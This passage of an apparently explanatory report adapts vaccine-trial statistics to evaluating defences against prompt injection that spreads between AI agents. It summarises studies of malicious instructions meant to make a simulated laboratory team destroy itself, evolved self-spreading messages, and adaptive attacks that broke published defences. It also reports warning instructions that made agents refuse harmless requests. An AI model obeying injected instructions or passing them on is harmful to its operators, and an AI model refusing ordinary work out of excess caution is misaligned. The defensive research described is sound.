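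Unequal group sizes create a further problem. Morozova and colleagues found in simulations that when every group has exactly one treated member and group sizes vary, the estimated effect can have the wrong sign even if the treatment has no effect on spread. Suppose an evaluator gives a useless filter to one agent in each of 100 teams of two and 100 teams of ten, and that 10% of agents in the small teams and 40% in the large teams are compromised. The filtered agents come equally from both team sizes, so 25% of them are compromised. Nine in ten unfiltered agents are in large teams, so 37% of them are compromised. The useless filter therefore seems to prevent about a third of compromises. Comparing only teams of the same size removes this error.

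These results come from models in which an infected individual never recovers. Eck and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that more realistic models would behave similarly. Agents that fall for the same file again after operators reset them fit the model less well than most patients do. Morozova and colleagues expect reversals to be less likely when spread within groups is weak compared with the outside source. The risk of a reversal is greatest when the test uses small, tightly connected teams and the safeguard mainly stops onward spread.

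### Repeated exposure

A comparison can mislead even when no agent influences another. Suppose a filter cuts the chance of compromise from 10% to 4% per exposure. After one exposure, its efficacy is 60%. But an agent may read poisoned material repeatedly, and one failure is enough to compromise it. After n independent exposures, the share of agents compromised is 1 − 0.9ⁿ without the filter and 1 − 0.96ⁿ with it, so the measured efficacy falls as n grows.

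| Exposures | Without the filter | With the leaky filter | Apparent efficacy | With an all-or-nothing filter | Apparent efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 60% | 4% | 60% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 33.5% | 49% | 26.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 55.8% | 36% | 35.1% | 60% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 87.0% | 13% | 39.8% | 60% |

At the fiftieth exposure, the filter still blocks 60% of the compromises that the exposure would otherwise cause. It delays the point at which half the agents are compromised from the 7th exposure to the 17th. Its apparent efficacy falls because almost every agent without the filter has already been compromised, while more agents with it are still being compromised.

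Leaky protection reduces the risk at every exposure but never removes it, while all-or-nothing protection makes some agents fully immune and does nothing for the others. Smith, Rodrigues and Fine drew this distinction for vaccines in 1984. In the table, the all-or-nothing filter fully protects 60% of agents. A test with one exposure per agent can't distinguish the two filters, but after 50 exposures the leaky filter leaves more than twice as many agents compromised.

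The right measure of efficacy depends on the kind of protection. For all-or-nothing protection, the ratio of the total shares compromised stays correct, as the table shows. For leaky protection, the ratio of the hazards (the rates of new compromises among agents that are still clean) stays correct if agents are otherwise alike. If the hazard ratio is used for an all-or-nothing filter, the estimated efficacy climbs from 60% to about 93% by the 21st exposure, because by then most of the clean agents with the filter are immune.

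Whether a safeguard's protection is leaky or all-or-nothing depends partly on its design. A model that sometimes follows an injected instruction and sometimes ignores it gives leaky protection, and retries raise the chance that an attack succeeds, as they did in *AgentWorm*. A permission limit that blocks an action outright is closer to all-or-nothing. A filter that matches exact wording may stop every copy of one text and no copy of another, so its failures depend more on the text than on the agent.

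Unlike vaccine researchers, evaluators of agents can test this by restoring an agent to the same saved state and exposing it again. After 100 exposures per agent, every agent with the leaky filter would have failed about four times, while 60% of agents with the all-or-nothing filter would never have failed and the rest would have failed about ten times.

### Depletion of susceptible agents

Comparing hazards can also mislead when some agents are more exposed than others. The most exposed agents tend to fail first and drop out of the comparison. This happens faster without the safeguard, so after a while the agents without it that have not yet failed tend to be less exposed than those with it. Epidemiologists call this depletion of susceptibles.

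Suppose half the agents read one poisoned item a day and half read 20, with the same leaky filter as before. On the first day, 49% of agents without the filter and 30% of those with it are compromised. On the second day, 19.3% of the remaining clean agents without the filter are compromised, compared with 20.3% of those with it, so the filter looks slightly harmful even though it hasn't changed. This happens because nearly 90% of the heavy readers without the filter were compromised on the first day, while almost half of those with it are still clean and still reading 20 poisoned items a day. The two-day totals still correctly show that the filter helps, with 59% of agents compromised without it and 44% with it.

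*Estimation of vaccine efficacy in a repeated measures study* shows that vaccine studies have the same problem, because the hazard ratio for first episodes is a biased estimate of efficacy per exposure when exposure is uneven.

Depletion also distorts estimates of how many compromises a safeguard prevented, which matters when operators introduce the safeguard gradually. Jia and colleagues illustrate this with a randomised trial of six people. Two receive a vaccine at the start, two halfway through, and two never. By the halfway point, one of the two people waiting for the vaccine and one of the two who will never get it have been infected. In the second half, the other person who never gets the vaccine is infected, and no vaccinated person is.

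A popular method estimates infections averted by multiplying the difference in hazards in each period by the number of vaccinated people still uninfected, then adding up the periods. This gives 2 × (1/2 − 0) = 1 for the first half and 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 for the second, for a total of 4. Comparing the total share infected in each arm gives the correct answer, which is 3. The popular method overcounts because it assumes that all three vaccinated people would have reached the halfway point uninfected without the vaccine. Two of them were protected from the start, and one of those two would probably have been infected by then without it.

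In their simulations, the method substantially overestimated infections averted when R was about 3.6 and the vaccine was 90% effective. It barely misestimated deaths averted as long as no more than 10% of infections were fatal, because few people then left the group at risk. By the same logic, an evaluator of agents should worry more about hazards when counting compromises than when counting a rare harm.

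### Holding exposure fixed

In a controlled challenge, the evaluator gives the same poisoned item to agents with and without the safeguard, each in its own isolated run. Neighbouring agents therefore can't dilute or reverse the result, and every agent has the same number of exposures. Deliberately infecting people raises serious ethical problems, but an evaluator can compromise a test agent in a sandbox and then delete it. Wu and colleagues' inherited-work scenarios are close to this design.

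A challenge measures per-exposure efficacy, the proportional reduction in the chance of compromise at a single exposure. O'Hagan, Lipsitch and Hernán (2014) write in *Estimating the per-exposure effect of infectious disease interventions* that this measure appeals to many investigators because they regard it as independent of how much exposure a population has, so they can use it in simulations of the total disease burden.

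However, a challenge tests only the exposure itself. In the example with pairs, a challenge from outside would show a reduction from 20% to 19% and miss nearly all of the safeguard's value. To measure onward spread, the evaluator would need a separate challenge in which clean agents read the output of compromised agents. Even with both results, predicting the overall effect requires a model of which agents read which outputs.

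### Measuring exposure

The evaluator can also let agents interact freely, record every exposure and calculate compromises per exposure. Vaccine researchers mostly can't do this. Stensrud (2021), in *Vaccine effects*, quotes O'Hagan and colleagues' remark that each person's exposure history "is rarely, if ever, available". The method is more feasible for agents because software can log every file an agent opens, but the evaluator must then store and search a great deal of possibly confidential text.

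The evaluator should count poisoned items before they reach any filter. If a filter removes hidden instructions before the agent sees them, a log of what reached the agent will show few exposures, nearly all of them cases the filter missed, and the evaluation won't credit the filter for the ones it caught. A search of the log will also undercount exposures if it misses reworded copies.

Operators may also let agents with the filter read more, so exposure isn't randomised even when it is measured. Gonçalves and colleagues show that separating a vaccine's own effect from its effect on behaviour requires data on whatever influences both behaviour and disease. For agents, task difficulty could influence both how much an agent reads and how easily it is misled. If operators don't know which agents have the filter, as in a blinded vaccine trial, they can't react to it, but the result then leaves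 out a reaction that may well occur in deployment.

Differences in timing can bias measures of onward spread. A common measure is the share of a compromised agent's partners that are compromised by the end of the test. *Identification of causal intervention effects under contagion* (2019) proves that such a measure can suggest that a treatment reduces spread even when nothing spreads between partners. A safeguard that delays an agent's compromise leaves less time between that compromise and the end of the test, so the agent's partners have less time to be compromised from outside. Following every partner for the same length of time after the agent's compromise removes this difference if the outside risk is steady.

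### Changing the question or the unit

An evaluator can randomise whole groups and measure an effect that includes differences in exposure, instead of trying to equalise exposure. In the example, this means comparing 19% with 28%, which gives the effect of full adoption without dilution or reversal. This comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the carrier's own resistance.

In the pairs, randomising whole pairs requires a much smaller sample than flipping a coin for each agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, an evaluator would need about 460 pairs when randomising whole pairs, but about 31,000 when randomising each agent, because the difference is then less than one percentage point. The usual objection to randomising groups is that they carry less information than the same number of separate agents, but here the larger effect more than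 makes up for that loss. In larger groups, the design effect can remove this advantage.

Eck and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate a safeguard's effect on the individual agent that carries it without randomising each agent independently. One is to reweight the results so that agents with and without the safeguard have the same mix of neighbours. This works only if the design produces every combination the weights need, and a test that safeguards exactly one agent in each pair never produces a pair with two safeguarded agents. The other is to fit a model of transmission with separate terms for susceptibility and onward spread. This requires knowing when each agent was compromised and whom it could reach, and the estimate's accuracy depends on the model's assumptions about recovery and about files that stay infectious after an agent has been cleaned.

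## What have laboratory tests of safeguards measured and found?

Laboratory evaluators can avoid most of the biases of comparing agents within one group, because they can run the whole group with and without the safeguard and compare the two runs. They first set up a team of agents, plant a poisoned document and let the team work until nothing more can spread. Then they restore every file and memory to its starting state, install the safeguard, and run the same team on the same task with the same document.

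### A paired test, step by step

1. Draw up a list of scenarios. Each one fixes the agents' roles and tools, who can read whose output, the task, the attack, and the agent or file where the attack enters. Keep some scenarios back until the safeguard is final.
2. Decide before the first run what counts as a compromise, as harm and as a finished task, and when a run ends.
3. Run each scenario from the same saved state with and without the attack, and each of those with and without the safeguard. The runs without an attack show how often agents fail unaided and what the safeguard costs in ordinary work.
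4. Add a no-interaction control, in which the attack enters as before but nothing a compromised agent writes reaches the others.
5. Vary coverage, for example from none of the agents to a quarter, half, three quarters and all of them. Draw the carriers at random each time, and count compromises separately for agents with and without the safeguard.
6. Repeat every condition several times, in random order, in case the provider changes the model while the test is under way.
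7. Analyse by run. Reduce each run to one number, average the repeats, and subtract within each scenario.

If the safeguard did nothing, each scenario's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. With 12 scenarios, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2¹², or about 0.0005.

Reruns are similar but not identical, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random and agents working in parallel may send their messages in a different order. Once one message differs, the runs diverge. If a single pair of runs has an outbreak only in the unprotected run, the difference may therefore be due to chance, which is why step 6 includes repeats.

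Pairing still reduces the number of runs a test needs. Suppose outbreaks occur in 10% of runs in half the scenarios and in 90% of runs in the other half. The variance between runs is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from differences between scenarios. Those differences cancel when the evaluator subtracts the outbreak rate with the safeguard from the rate without it in the same scenario, which leaves a variance of 0.09. If the safeguard has no effect, the paired test therefore needs only 36% as many runs as an unpaired test for the same precision.

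More repeats can't make up for too few scenarios. Say there are J scenarios with r repeats per condition, the safeguard's true effect varies between scenarios with standard deviation τ, and the variance between repeats is v₁ with the safeguard and v₀ without it. Then:

Variance of the average effect = τ²/J + (v₁ + v₀)/(J × r)

With τ = 0.2 and both variances at 0.15, running 12 scenarios 3 times each gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Running those scenarios 30 times each lowers it to 6.5 points. Running 120 scenarios 3 times each takes the same number of runs but lowers it to 3.4 points.

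### What interaction adds

The no-interaction control shows whether a safeguard works on spread or only on the first exposure. Take a team of ten agents with these average numbers of compromised agents per run:

| | Links open | Links blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| With the filter | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The filter prevents 2.5 compromises when the agents can reach one another and 0.2 when they can't, so nearly all of its benefit depends on contact between agents.

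However, blocking links can cause failures unrelated to the attack, because an agent may wait for a message that never comes. One way to avoid this is to replace the compromised agent's messages with those it sent in the attack-free run of the same scenario.

Few published evaluations include such a control. Yang and colleagues separate failures that a lone agent would have had anyway from those that interaction makes worse, those that appear only when agents or steps are combined, and those, such as collusion, that can exist only between agents. Of the 44 evaluations they audited, 21 concerned an attack that could also be tried on a single agent, and only six of these ran the comparison. In 36 evaluations there was something to measure with no single-agent counterpart, and 12 of these varied the relation between agents that was supposed to matter. (Some evaluations fall into both groups.)

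Studies that don't test a lone agent for comparison show that an attack succeeds, but not which kind of safeguard would help. Hardening each agent may be enough if a lone agent would have failed in the same way, but if the failure only happens when agents interact, it makes sense to spend more of the budget on controls on messages and shared files.

Detailed logs show the order of events but not which event caused which. To identify causes, Yang and colleagues recommend controlled replay or ablation. For example, an evaluator can restore the receiving agent to its state before it read a suspect message, remove the suspect passage, and see how often the failure still follows. Twenty of the audited evaluations recorded full logs, but only one reported a graph of which events depended on which.

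### Instructions and false memories in a team of seven

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different jobs. After the agents had processed two messages, they sent one agent a malicious instruction meant to make the team destroy the laboratory. They chose the recipient at random, excluding the manager, which had authority over the others, and the robot technician, which would probably have acted at once without passing the instruction on.

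The researchers tested four safeguards. Two were paragraphs of instructions, one telling agents to be alert to manipulation and the other also telling them to warn other agents. The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, were false memories of receiving an unrelated malicious request. The passive vaccine was a memory of refusing the request, and the active vaccine was a memory of refusing it and alerting the other agents.

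The team ran each condition 36 times on each of five OpenAI models from 2024, using 12 attack texts three times each. In a separate experiment, they gave 30 agents with realistic message histories six harmless but odd requests and counted how often the agents complied. The table adds up the five models:

| Safeguard on all seven agents | Runs ending in an explosion, of 180 | Harmless requests accepted |
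|---|---|---|
| None | 42 (23.3%) | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 23 (12.8%) | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 22 (12.2%) | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 30 (16.7%) | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 18 (10.0%) | 87.6% |

Either every agent had the safeguard or none did. When every agent has it, there are no unprotected agents, so the total effect and the overall effect are equal. For the active vaccine, both are a fall of 13.3 percentage points in the share of runs that end in an explosion. The design can't estimate a direct or an indirect effect.

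Active safeguards are supposed to work partly through warnings to other agents. The active vaccine did better than the passive one, but the difference could be due to chance. Even a statistically reliable difference could come from stronger resistance in each agent rather than from the warnings. Giving the active vaccine to only one or two of the seven agents and observing the rest would show whether the warnings help.

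Peigné and colleagues conclude that active vaccines are the most reliable of the four safeguards, but the difference of 18 explosions against 22 and 23 for the two kinds of instructions is weak support for a ranking. The 180 runs also share 12 attack texts, so they provide only 12 observations for a claim about attacks in general. The averages also hide a possible harmful effect of instructions on GPT-3.5, where explosions rose from 5 in 36 runs without a safeguard to 10 with passive instructions and 12 with active ones. The rise from 5 to 12 has a p-value of about 0.09, so it may be noise, but it is still a reason not to assume that a warning is harmless on every model.

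A run counted as safe if the agents stopped exchanging messages or reached a message limit, so only the separate test of harmless requests could show whether a safeguard had stopped the team from working. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had no explosions in 72 runs with either passive or active instructions, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with passive instructions and to 16.7% with active ones.

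The instructions cause the loss of cooperation in the paper's title. On average, the vaccines did not reduce cooperation. On the same version of GPT-4o, the passive vaccine also prevented every explosion in 36 runs, while agents still accepted 91.7% of odd requests. Zero explosions in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that compliance with odd requests is only a proxy for collaboration. It measures one agent at a time, and a direct test would count how often the seven agents finish their research.

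### A detector for the whole group

*INFA-Guard* presents a safeguard that monitors a group of agents from outside. A trained detector uses the agents' messages to classify each agent as an original attacker, an agent converted by the attackers, or benign. The safeguard replaces the attackers with copies of a benign agent and has a language model rewrite the converted agents' replies. Earlier detectors such as G-Safeguard look for the original attackers and cut their links.

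The case for treating converted agents separately rests on a preliminary test. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for malicious tools when the researchers dealt only with the original attackers than when they also dealt with the converted agents. This is evidence that spread can continue after the source is gone.

The main comparison uses two outcomes. The agent-level attack success rate is the share of agents that give a wrong answer or behave maliciously. The group-level outcome is the share of tasks on which the majority of agents answers correctly or, for tool attacks, resists. With GPT-4o-mini, after three rounds in randomly drawn networks, the results were:

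| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% of agents / 41.7% of majorities right | 31.7% / 68.3% | 23.3% / 76.7% |
| Misleading prompts, general knowledge | 41.0% / 60.0% | 17.5% / 81.7% | 15.0% / 85.0% |
| Misleading prompts, mathematics | 18.0% / 81.7% | 6.7% / 93.3% | 6.7% / 93.3% |
| Malicious tools | 67.5% / 33.3% | 13.1% / 88.7% | 2.1% / 98.3% |
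| Poisoned memories | 38.3% / 63.3% | 18.0% / 83.3% | 6.1% / 96.7% |

The two figures in each cell add up to almost exactly 100%. If agents erred independently, a majority would be right much more often than a single agent. With five agents that are each wrong 23.3% of the time, for instance, the majority would be right 91% of the time, but the measured figure is 76.7%. Most likely, the agents in a run usually all end up right or all end up wrong. If so, a majority vote offers little protection, and the two figures measure nearly the same thing.

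The tests also seem to have used only about 60 tasks per condition, since most of the majority figures are multiples of 1/60. If so, INFA-Guard's lead over G-Safeguard on common-sense questions is 46 tasks to 41, which could easily be chance. Its lead on poisoned memories, 58 to 50, is more convincing. Both detectors clearly beat no defence on every attack in the table except mathematics, where there was less to prevent.

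For the three sets of questions, the attack success rate includes ordinary mistakes, so a detector that stopped every attack might still score about the same. The comparison has no attack-free condition, so it can't show how much of the remaining 15% rate on general knowledge was due to the attack.

The ranking of safeguards changed with the attack and the model. AgentSafe, which restricts what information agents can reach, cut tool attacks on Qwen3-235B from 14.3% to 0.3%, while INFA-Guard cut them to 3.7%. With poisoned memories on the same model, agents did slightly worse with AgentSafe (47.7%) than with no defence (44.0%; lower is better).

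The study estimates the overall effect of monitoring a whole group of agents with a detector. Because no single agent carries the safeguard, direct and indirect effects could be measured only if the detector watched part of the network. Here too, coverage was either zero or complete.

### One paragraph of warning

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, built two systems to study ideas and goals that agents pass on by persuading one another. In the first, six coding agents share a project for 30 turns each. One starts out compromised and can only send messages. In the second, a compromised agent talks to a clean one, both lose their conversation history, and the newly compromised agent then meets the next clean agent. It keeps only what it wrote to its files, so this chain tests whether a compromise can last over many hops.

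The researchers used a language model to rewrite candidate messages over several generations, keeping those that spread best. The resulting messages promoted an ideology or an action, and the actions ranged from leaving an advertisement to running an unknown program. In the chains, the action messages spread steadily among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers then added one paragraph to the clean agents' standing instructions, warning them that some agents carry self-spreading ideas and telling them not to comply with a request to do something and pass it on. They wrote the paragraph in one attempt, without tuning. The action messages stopped spreading altogether, and in many cases the warned agent persuaded the compromised one to delete the instruction from its own files.

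At the first hop, the test is close to a controlled challenge, because the same compromised agent meets a clean agent with or without the warning. It measures how far the warning lowers susceptibility at one contact. Every later agent in the chain also has the warning, so the result for the whole chain is the total effect at full coverage. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not mix warned and unwarned agents. The cures suggest a positive indirect effect, because an agent without the warning benefited from meeting one that had it. Testing a mixed group would show how large that benefit is. Warning a few well-connected agents might provide most of the protection.

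The error bars on these chains are too narrow to support claims about whole outbreaks. To keep the numbers manageable, the researchers ran a fixed number of conversations at each hop and divided them among the agents compromised at the previous hop. They treated the results of earlier hops as fixed when calculating the uncertainty at each hop, and they note that the true variation at later hops is probably larger. Measuring how much outbreaks vary would require repeating the whole chain.

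The warning may also make agents refuse ordinary handoffs. Agents in a team constantly receive requests to do something and tell a colleague, and the warning, read literally, forbids this. The tests of the warning measured only spread, so given what Peigné and colleagues found about instructions, an evaluator should count refused handoffs before recommending it.

In the chains, 88% of compromised agents had stored the message in a file that the system loads into their standing instructions. These agents compromised the next agent in 55% of conversations. Agents that had stored it in an ordinary file compromised the next agent in only 17%, mostly because they never brought the subject up. Making the standing instructions read-only might reduce transmission, but the effect could be smaller than the two-thirds difference between these rates. The agents chose where to store the message, and those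 that chose an ordinary file may have been less convinced to begin with. A paired test with write permission switched on and off would measure the effect of the safeguard itself.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They broke most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Those defences protect individual models and agents rather than networks, but a safeguard that an attacker can defeat at one contact will usually fail at the next.

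The chemistry laboratory and INFA-Guard's quizzes both used attacks that were fixed before the safeguard was added. Peigné and colleagues list the simplicity of their attacks as a major limitation. Their results and INFA-Guard's are best read as evidence of protection against attackers who don't know about the safeguard.

In a harder test of the warning paragraph, Papadopoulos and colleagues reran their search for 15 generations against agents that carried it, and let the program proposing new messages read the full failed conversations. None of the more than 150 messages got beyond one hop, and the only one they report as able to make that hop did so about 5% of the time. In a few other cases an agent carried out the action but refused to pass it on, so counting adoption alone would have missed the warning's main benefit.

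This result should only partly reassure an operator. The rule of three does not apply, because the 150 messages were derived from one another and the operator cares about the best message an attacker could find, not the average one. The search also covered only Claude Haiku 4.5 and was far smaller than the one behind the GPT-5.6 Luna attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. The study itself shows that a better search can succeed after a weaker one fails. Its standard method never found a way to spread one destructive action among unwarned Haiku agents, but the coding tool Claude Code did.

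Papadopoulos and colleagues give a reason to expect the warning to hold up better than most filters. Every message they could get to spread contained an open request to be copied, and the warning tells agents to look for that request. An attacker can freely reword the rest of the message but has trouble leaving the request out. The argument is weaker for attacks that don't rely on persuasion. In a simulated social network where ordinary messages failed to spread, the researchers had moderate success with a program that overwrote an agent's standing instructions as soon as the agent ran it. Limiting agents' permissions seems a more natural defence against that than a warning.

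In some chains, the ideology faded as agents retold it in their own words, but their habit of passing something on did not weaken. An evaluator who counts only agents that hold the original belief would miss this continued spread.

### Other networks and larger groups

INFA-Guard kept its lead, on average, when the researchers rearranged the agents into chains, trees and stars. They also tested the detector on larger groups without retraining it. After three rounds with 20 agents, the attack success rate was 20.9% without a defence and 9.1% with the detector, a 56% reduction. With 50 agents, the rate fell from 17.3% without a defence to 9.2% with the detector, a 47% reduction. The rate without a defence was still rising when the test stopped, so the benefit might have grown with more rounds. Three rounds are few for 50 agents, because an attack that moves one link per round reaches only agents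 within three links of its source.

The shape of the network made a bigger difference in the six-agent coding team. Adoption was low when the compromised agent could reach only one other agent, which had to pass the idea to the rest. The messages had evolved in a team where the compromised agent could reach everyone, and they mostly failed when the first recipient had to pass them on. A safeguard tested in the open team would have to stop many messages from a single source, while in the restricted team it would have little left to prevent.

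Results for a model don't transfer reliably from one setup to another either. GPT-5.4 resisted an ideology of AI supremacy in the coding team, but in the chains it was roughly as susceptible to the action messages as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted both, and even the agent that started with the message in its instructions refused to spread it. A safeguard that looks essential in tests on Haiku would therefore look useless in tests on Sonnet.

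The chains also used mostly idle agents, which exaggerates spread. Agents with coding tasks often focused on their work and failed to pass the message on, and agents became more suspicious when told they were meeting strangers on a social network. Field evidence also suggests that the chains overstate spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched public posts from Moltbook, the social platform for agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no clear case of one continuing from agent to agent. In the most prominent attempt, seven accounts posting in sync produced most of the traffic, and the other reposts ended when those accounts stopped.

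It is often hard to judge how closely an evaluation resembles a given deployment. According to Yang and colleagues, only 18 of the 44 evaluations state exactly how many agents took part. Membership was fixed in 42 of the 44, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents under one administrator. These tests can't show what happens when unknown agents join halfway through, which is normal on an open platform.

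### One model, one weakness

In most of these tests, all the agents in a group run the same model. That can make an attack look more dangerous than it would be in a mixed group. Suppose an attack has an R of 1.6 among agents that share a model. If half of them switch to a model that is immune to the attack, each compromised agent reaches half as many susceptible ones, R falls to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out without any safeguard. Papadopoulos and colleagues likewise expect ideologies to be less likely to survive in a varied population.

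Shared models can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. For example, an attack text might have to pass through three agents in turn, each with a filter that catches 90% of such texts. If the filters fail independently, one text in a thousand gets through all three. If they run on the same model and miss the same texts, one in ten gets through, and the second and third filters add nothing. A test that measured one filter's miss rate and cubed it would then underestimate the share of texts that get through by a factor of a hundred.

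An evaluator can easily check whether filters miss the same texts by sending each text past every filter and recording which ones get through. If a text that gets past one filter also gets past the next 90% of the time, instead of the 10% expected from independent filters, the two together protect little better than one. The check needs many different texts, because repeating one text would show only whether the filters agree about that text. Evaluators also need to repeat the check after every model update, since two filters that ran on different models may end up on the same one.

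## What is learned by randomising whole groups of agents?

Laboratory tests use attacks and tasks that the evaluator chose. To learn what a safeguard prevents in real use, an operator can make the same whole-group comparison with deployed agents. The operator identifies groups of agents that have little contact with other groups, picks some of the groups at random, and gives the safeguard to every agent in those groups and to none in the rest. At the end, the operator calculates one compromise rate per group and compares the rates of the two sets of groups. Statisticians call this cluster randomisation. *Assessment of Vaccine Herd Protection* lists workplaces, schools, households and entire villages among the groups that vaccine researchers can randomise.

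The idea of randomising whole groups of deployed agents comes from trials on people. Peigné and colleagues, Papadopoulos and colleagues and *INFA-Guard* all tested agent safeguards in simulated systems, so their results can't show how well such a trial would work in practice.

### Choosing groups that stay apart

The comparison relies on partial interference, the assumption that agents influence only others in their own group. If this holds, the groups without the safeguard show what happens when no agent has it.

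Grouping agents by customer often works best, because access controls already keep different customers' data apart. Grouping them by workspace within one company is weaker, because colleagues copy documents between workspaces, and the operator may have to merge the workspaces that share the most. Two agent teams that serve the same user are often too closely connected to be separate groups.

Agents belonging to unrelated customers can still share a tool, a memory service or a public website. In AISI's tests, agents in supposedly separate runs found one another's messages on GitHub. Such contact between groups usually makes a safeguard look less effective than it is. Suppose a safeguard only stops compromised agents from spreading the failure, so an agent's risk depends on whose output it reads. Suppose also that in isolated groups it lowers the share of compromised agents from 30% to 10%.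 If a quarter of what each agent reads comes from groups with the opposite assignment, the rates become roughly 25% and 15%, which halves the measured effect. If attackers concentrate on the unprotected groups, the experiment instead overstates the benefit.

An operator can look for such contact before the trial by planting a harmless marked sentence in one group's files and searching the other groups' logs for it. Finding the sentence there proves that a path exists. Its absence is weaker evidence that the groups are isolated, because an attack may take a route that the sentence didn't.

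### How many groups a trial needs

Suppose the operator expects the safeguard to lower the share of compromised agents from p₀ = 30% to p₁ = 20%. If agents were independent, each arm of the trial (the groups with the safeguard, or those without it) would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Here n is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 agents.

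Because the outcomes of agents in the same group are correlated, the operator multiplies the sample size per arm, n, by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of m = 20 agents and a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so each arm needs about 1,390 agents, or 70 groups.

Larger groups hardly reduce that number. With 200 agents per group, each arm still needs 60 groups. A higher ρ requires many more groups. When ρ is 0.47, the value calculated earlier for outbreaks that take off half the time, each arm needs about 145 groups of 20.

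But a safeguard that stops outbreaks can have a very large effect on whole groups. In the earlier example, filters on 80% of agents cut compromises from 30% to 5.2%. With ρ = 0.2, the same formula gives 8 groups per arm. The formula is unreliable for so few groups, so the operator should plan to use a permutation test.

Customers also differ in size. If v is the standard deviation of group size divided by its mean, the usual adjustment changes the design effect to 1 + [(1 + v²)m − 1]ρ. With v = 1, the design effect rises from 4.8 to 8.8, and each arm needs 128 groups instead of 70. *The ring vaccination trial* (2015), the published plan for an Ebola vaccine trial in Guinea, also advises a larger sample when group sizes vary widely, though it treats the event rate and ρ as more important.

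When groups differ in size, the average benefit per group can differ from the average per agent, so an operator should also choose which to estimate before seeing the results. Suppose a filter prevents compromises in 20% of agents at each of nine customers with 10 agents, and in none at a tenth customer with 910 agents. The average benefit is 18 percentage points per customer but 1.8 points per agent. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) covers both kinds of average for spillover effects.

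With few groups, chance may put most of the large customers in one arm. Stratification prevents this. The operator sorts groups into strata by traits that predict compromise, such as size, model and how much outside material they read, then randomises within each stratum. Matching goes further by pairing similar groups and randomising within each pair. This removes more of the variation between groups, but when a customer leaves, its partner usually drops out of the comparison too. Matched trials also need at least six pairs to reach significance at the 0.05 level, since with five the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.06. Broad strata seem safer for a business whose customers come and go.

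### Unvaccinated neighbours in Kolkata

In late 2004, researchers began a typhoid vaccine trial in a slum area of Kolkata, India, with about 62,000 residents. They divided the area into 80 neighbourhoods, sorted these into eight strata by ward and population, and randomised within each stratum. In 40 neighbourhoods they offered the typhoid vaccine to nearly everyone aged two or over. In the other 40 they offered a hepatitis A vaccine. Neither the residents nor the observers knew which vaccine each neighbourhood was offered. About 60% of residents in each group accepted. For the next two years, clinics and hospitals tested patients who had a fever.

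*Re-evaluating herd protection by Vi typhoid vaccine in a cluster randomized trial* (Ali, Sur and colleagues, 2019) gives these rates of typhoid per 1,000 person-years. The figures in the last column are adjusted for differences between the arms.

| | Typhoid vaccine neighbourhoods | Hepatitis A vaccine neighbourhoods | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated residents (total effect) | 0.93 | 2.65 | 61% (41 to 75) |
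| Unvaccinated residents (indirect effect) | 0.70 | 1.28 | 44% (2 to 69) |
| All residents (overall effect) | 0.84 | 2.10 | 57% (37 to 71) |

Among people who never received the typhoid vaccine, there were 16 cases in neighbourhoods where others had received it and 31 elsewhere. This is direct evidence that vaccinating some people also protects their unvaccinated neighbours, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only 47 cases.

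People at higher risk of typhoid were evidently more likely to accept a vaccine. In the neighbourhoods offered the hepatitis A vaccine, which does nothing against typhoid, residents who accepted it had twice as much typhoid as those who declined. In the typhoid vaccine neighbourhoods, vaccinated residents had a third more typhoid than unvaccinated ones, which could have made the vaccine look harmful if those neighbourhoods had been studied alone. Because both arms offered a vaccine, the researchers could compare acceptors with acceptors and decliners with decliners across the two arms. Halloran notes that such trials can estimate the indirect, total and overall effects, but in general they can't estimate the direct effect without further assumptions.

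The same problem would arise if an operator let users choose whether to switch on a filter, because users whose agents read a lot of outside material might be more likely to do so. Offering a different optional feature in the comparison groups would help identify similar users there, provided that the feature appeals to the same people and has no effect on compromises.

The neighbourhoods in Kolkata bordered one another, so typhoid could enter from outside and make the vaccine look less protective. Ali and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the households farthest from a boundary, known as the fried egg design. Among the innermost 25% of households, total protection rose from 61% to 82% and overall protection from 57% to 66%. These increases are only loosely consistent with typhoid entering from outside, because overall protection was lower, at 51%, among the innermost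 50% and 75%, and the estimate for unvaccinated residents fell from 44% to −14%, based on only 10 cases. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals overlap and that the inner group was too small to measure indirect protection.

An operator could similarly define a core of agents that read almost nothing from outside their group. The operator would have to choose the core based on what agents read before the trial, because the safeguard may change what they read. The groups would also have to be larger, so that enough agents remain after the operator excludes the outer ones.

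### Drawing lots for coverage too

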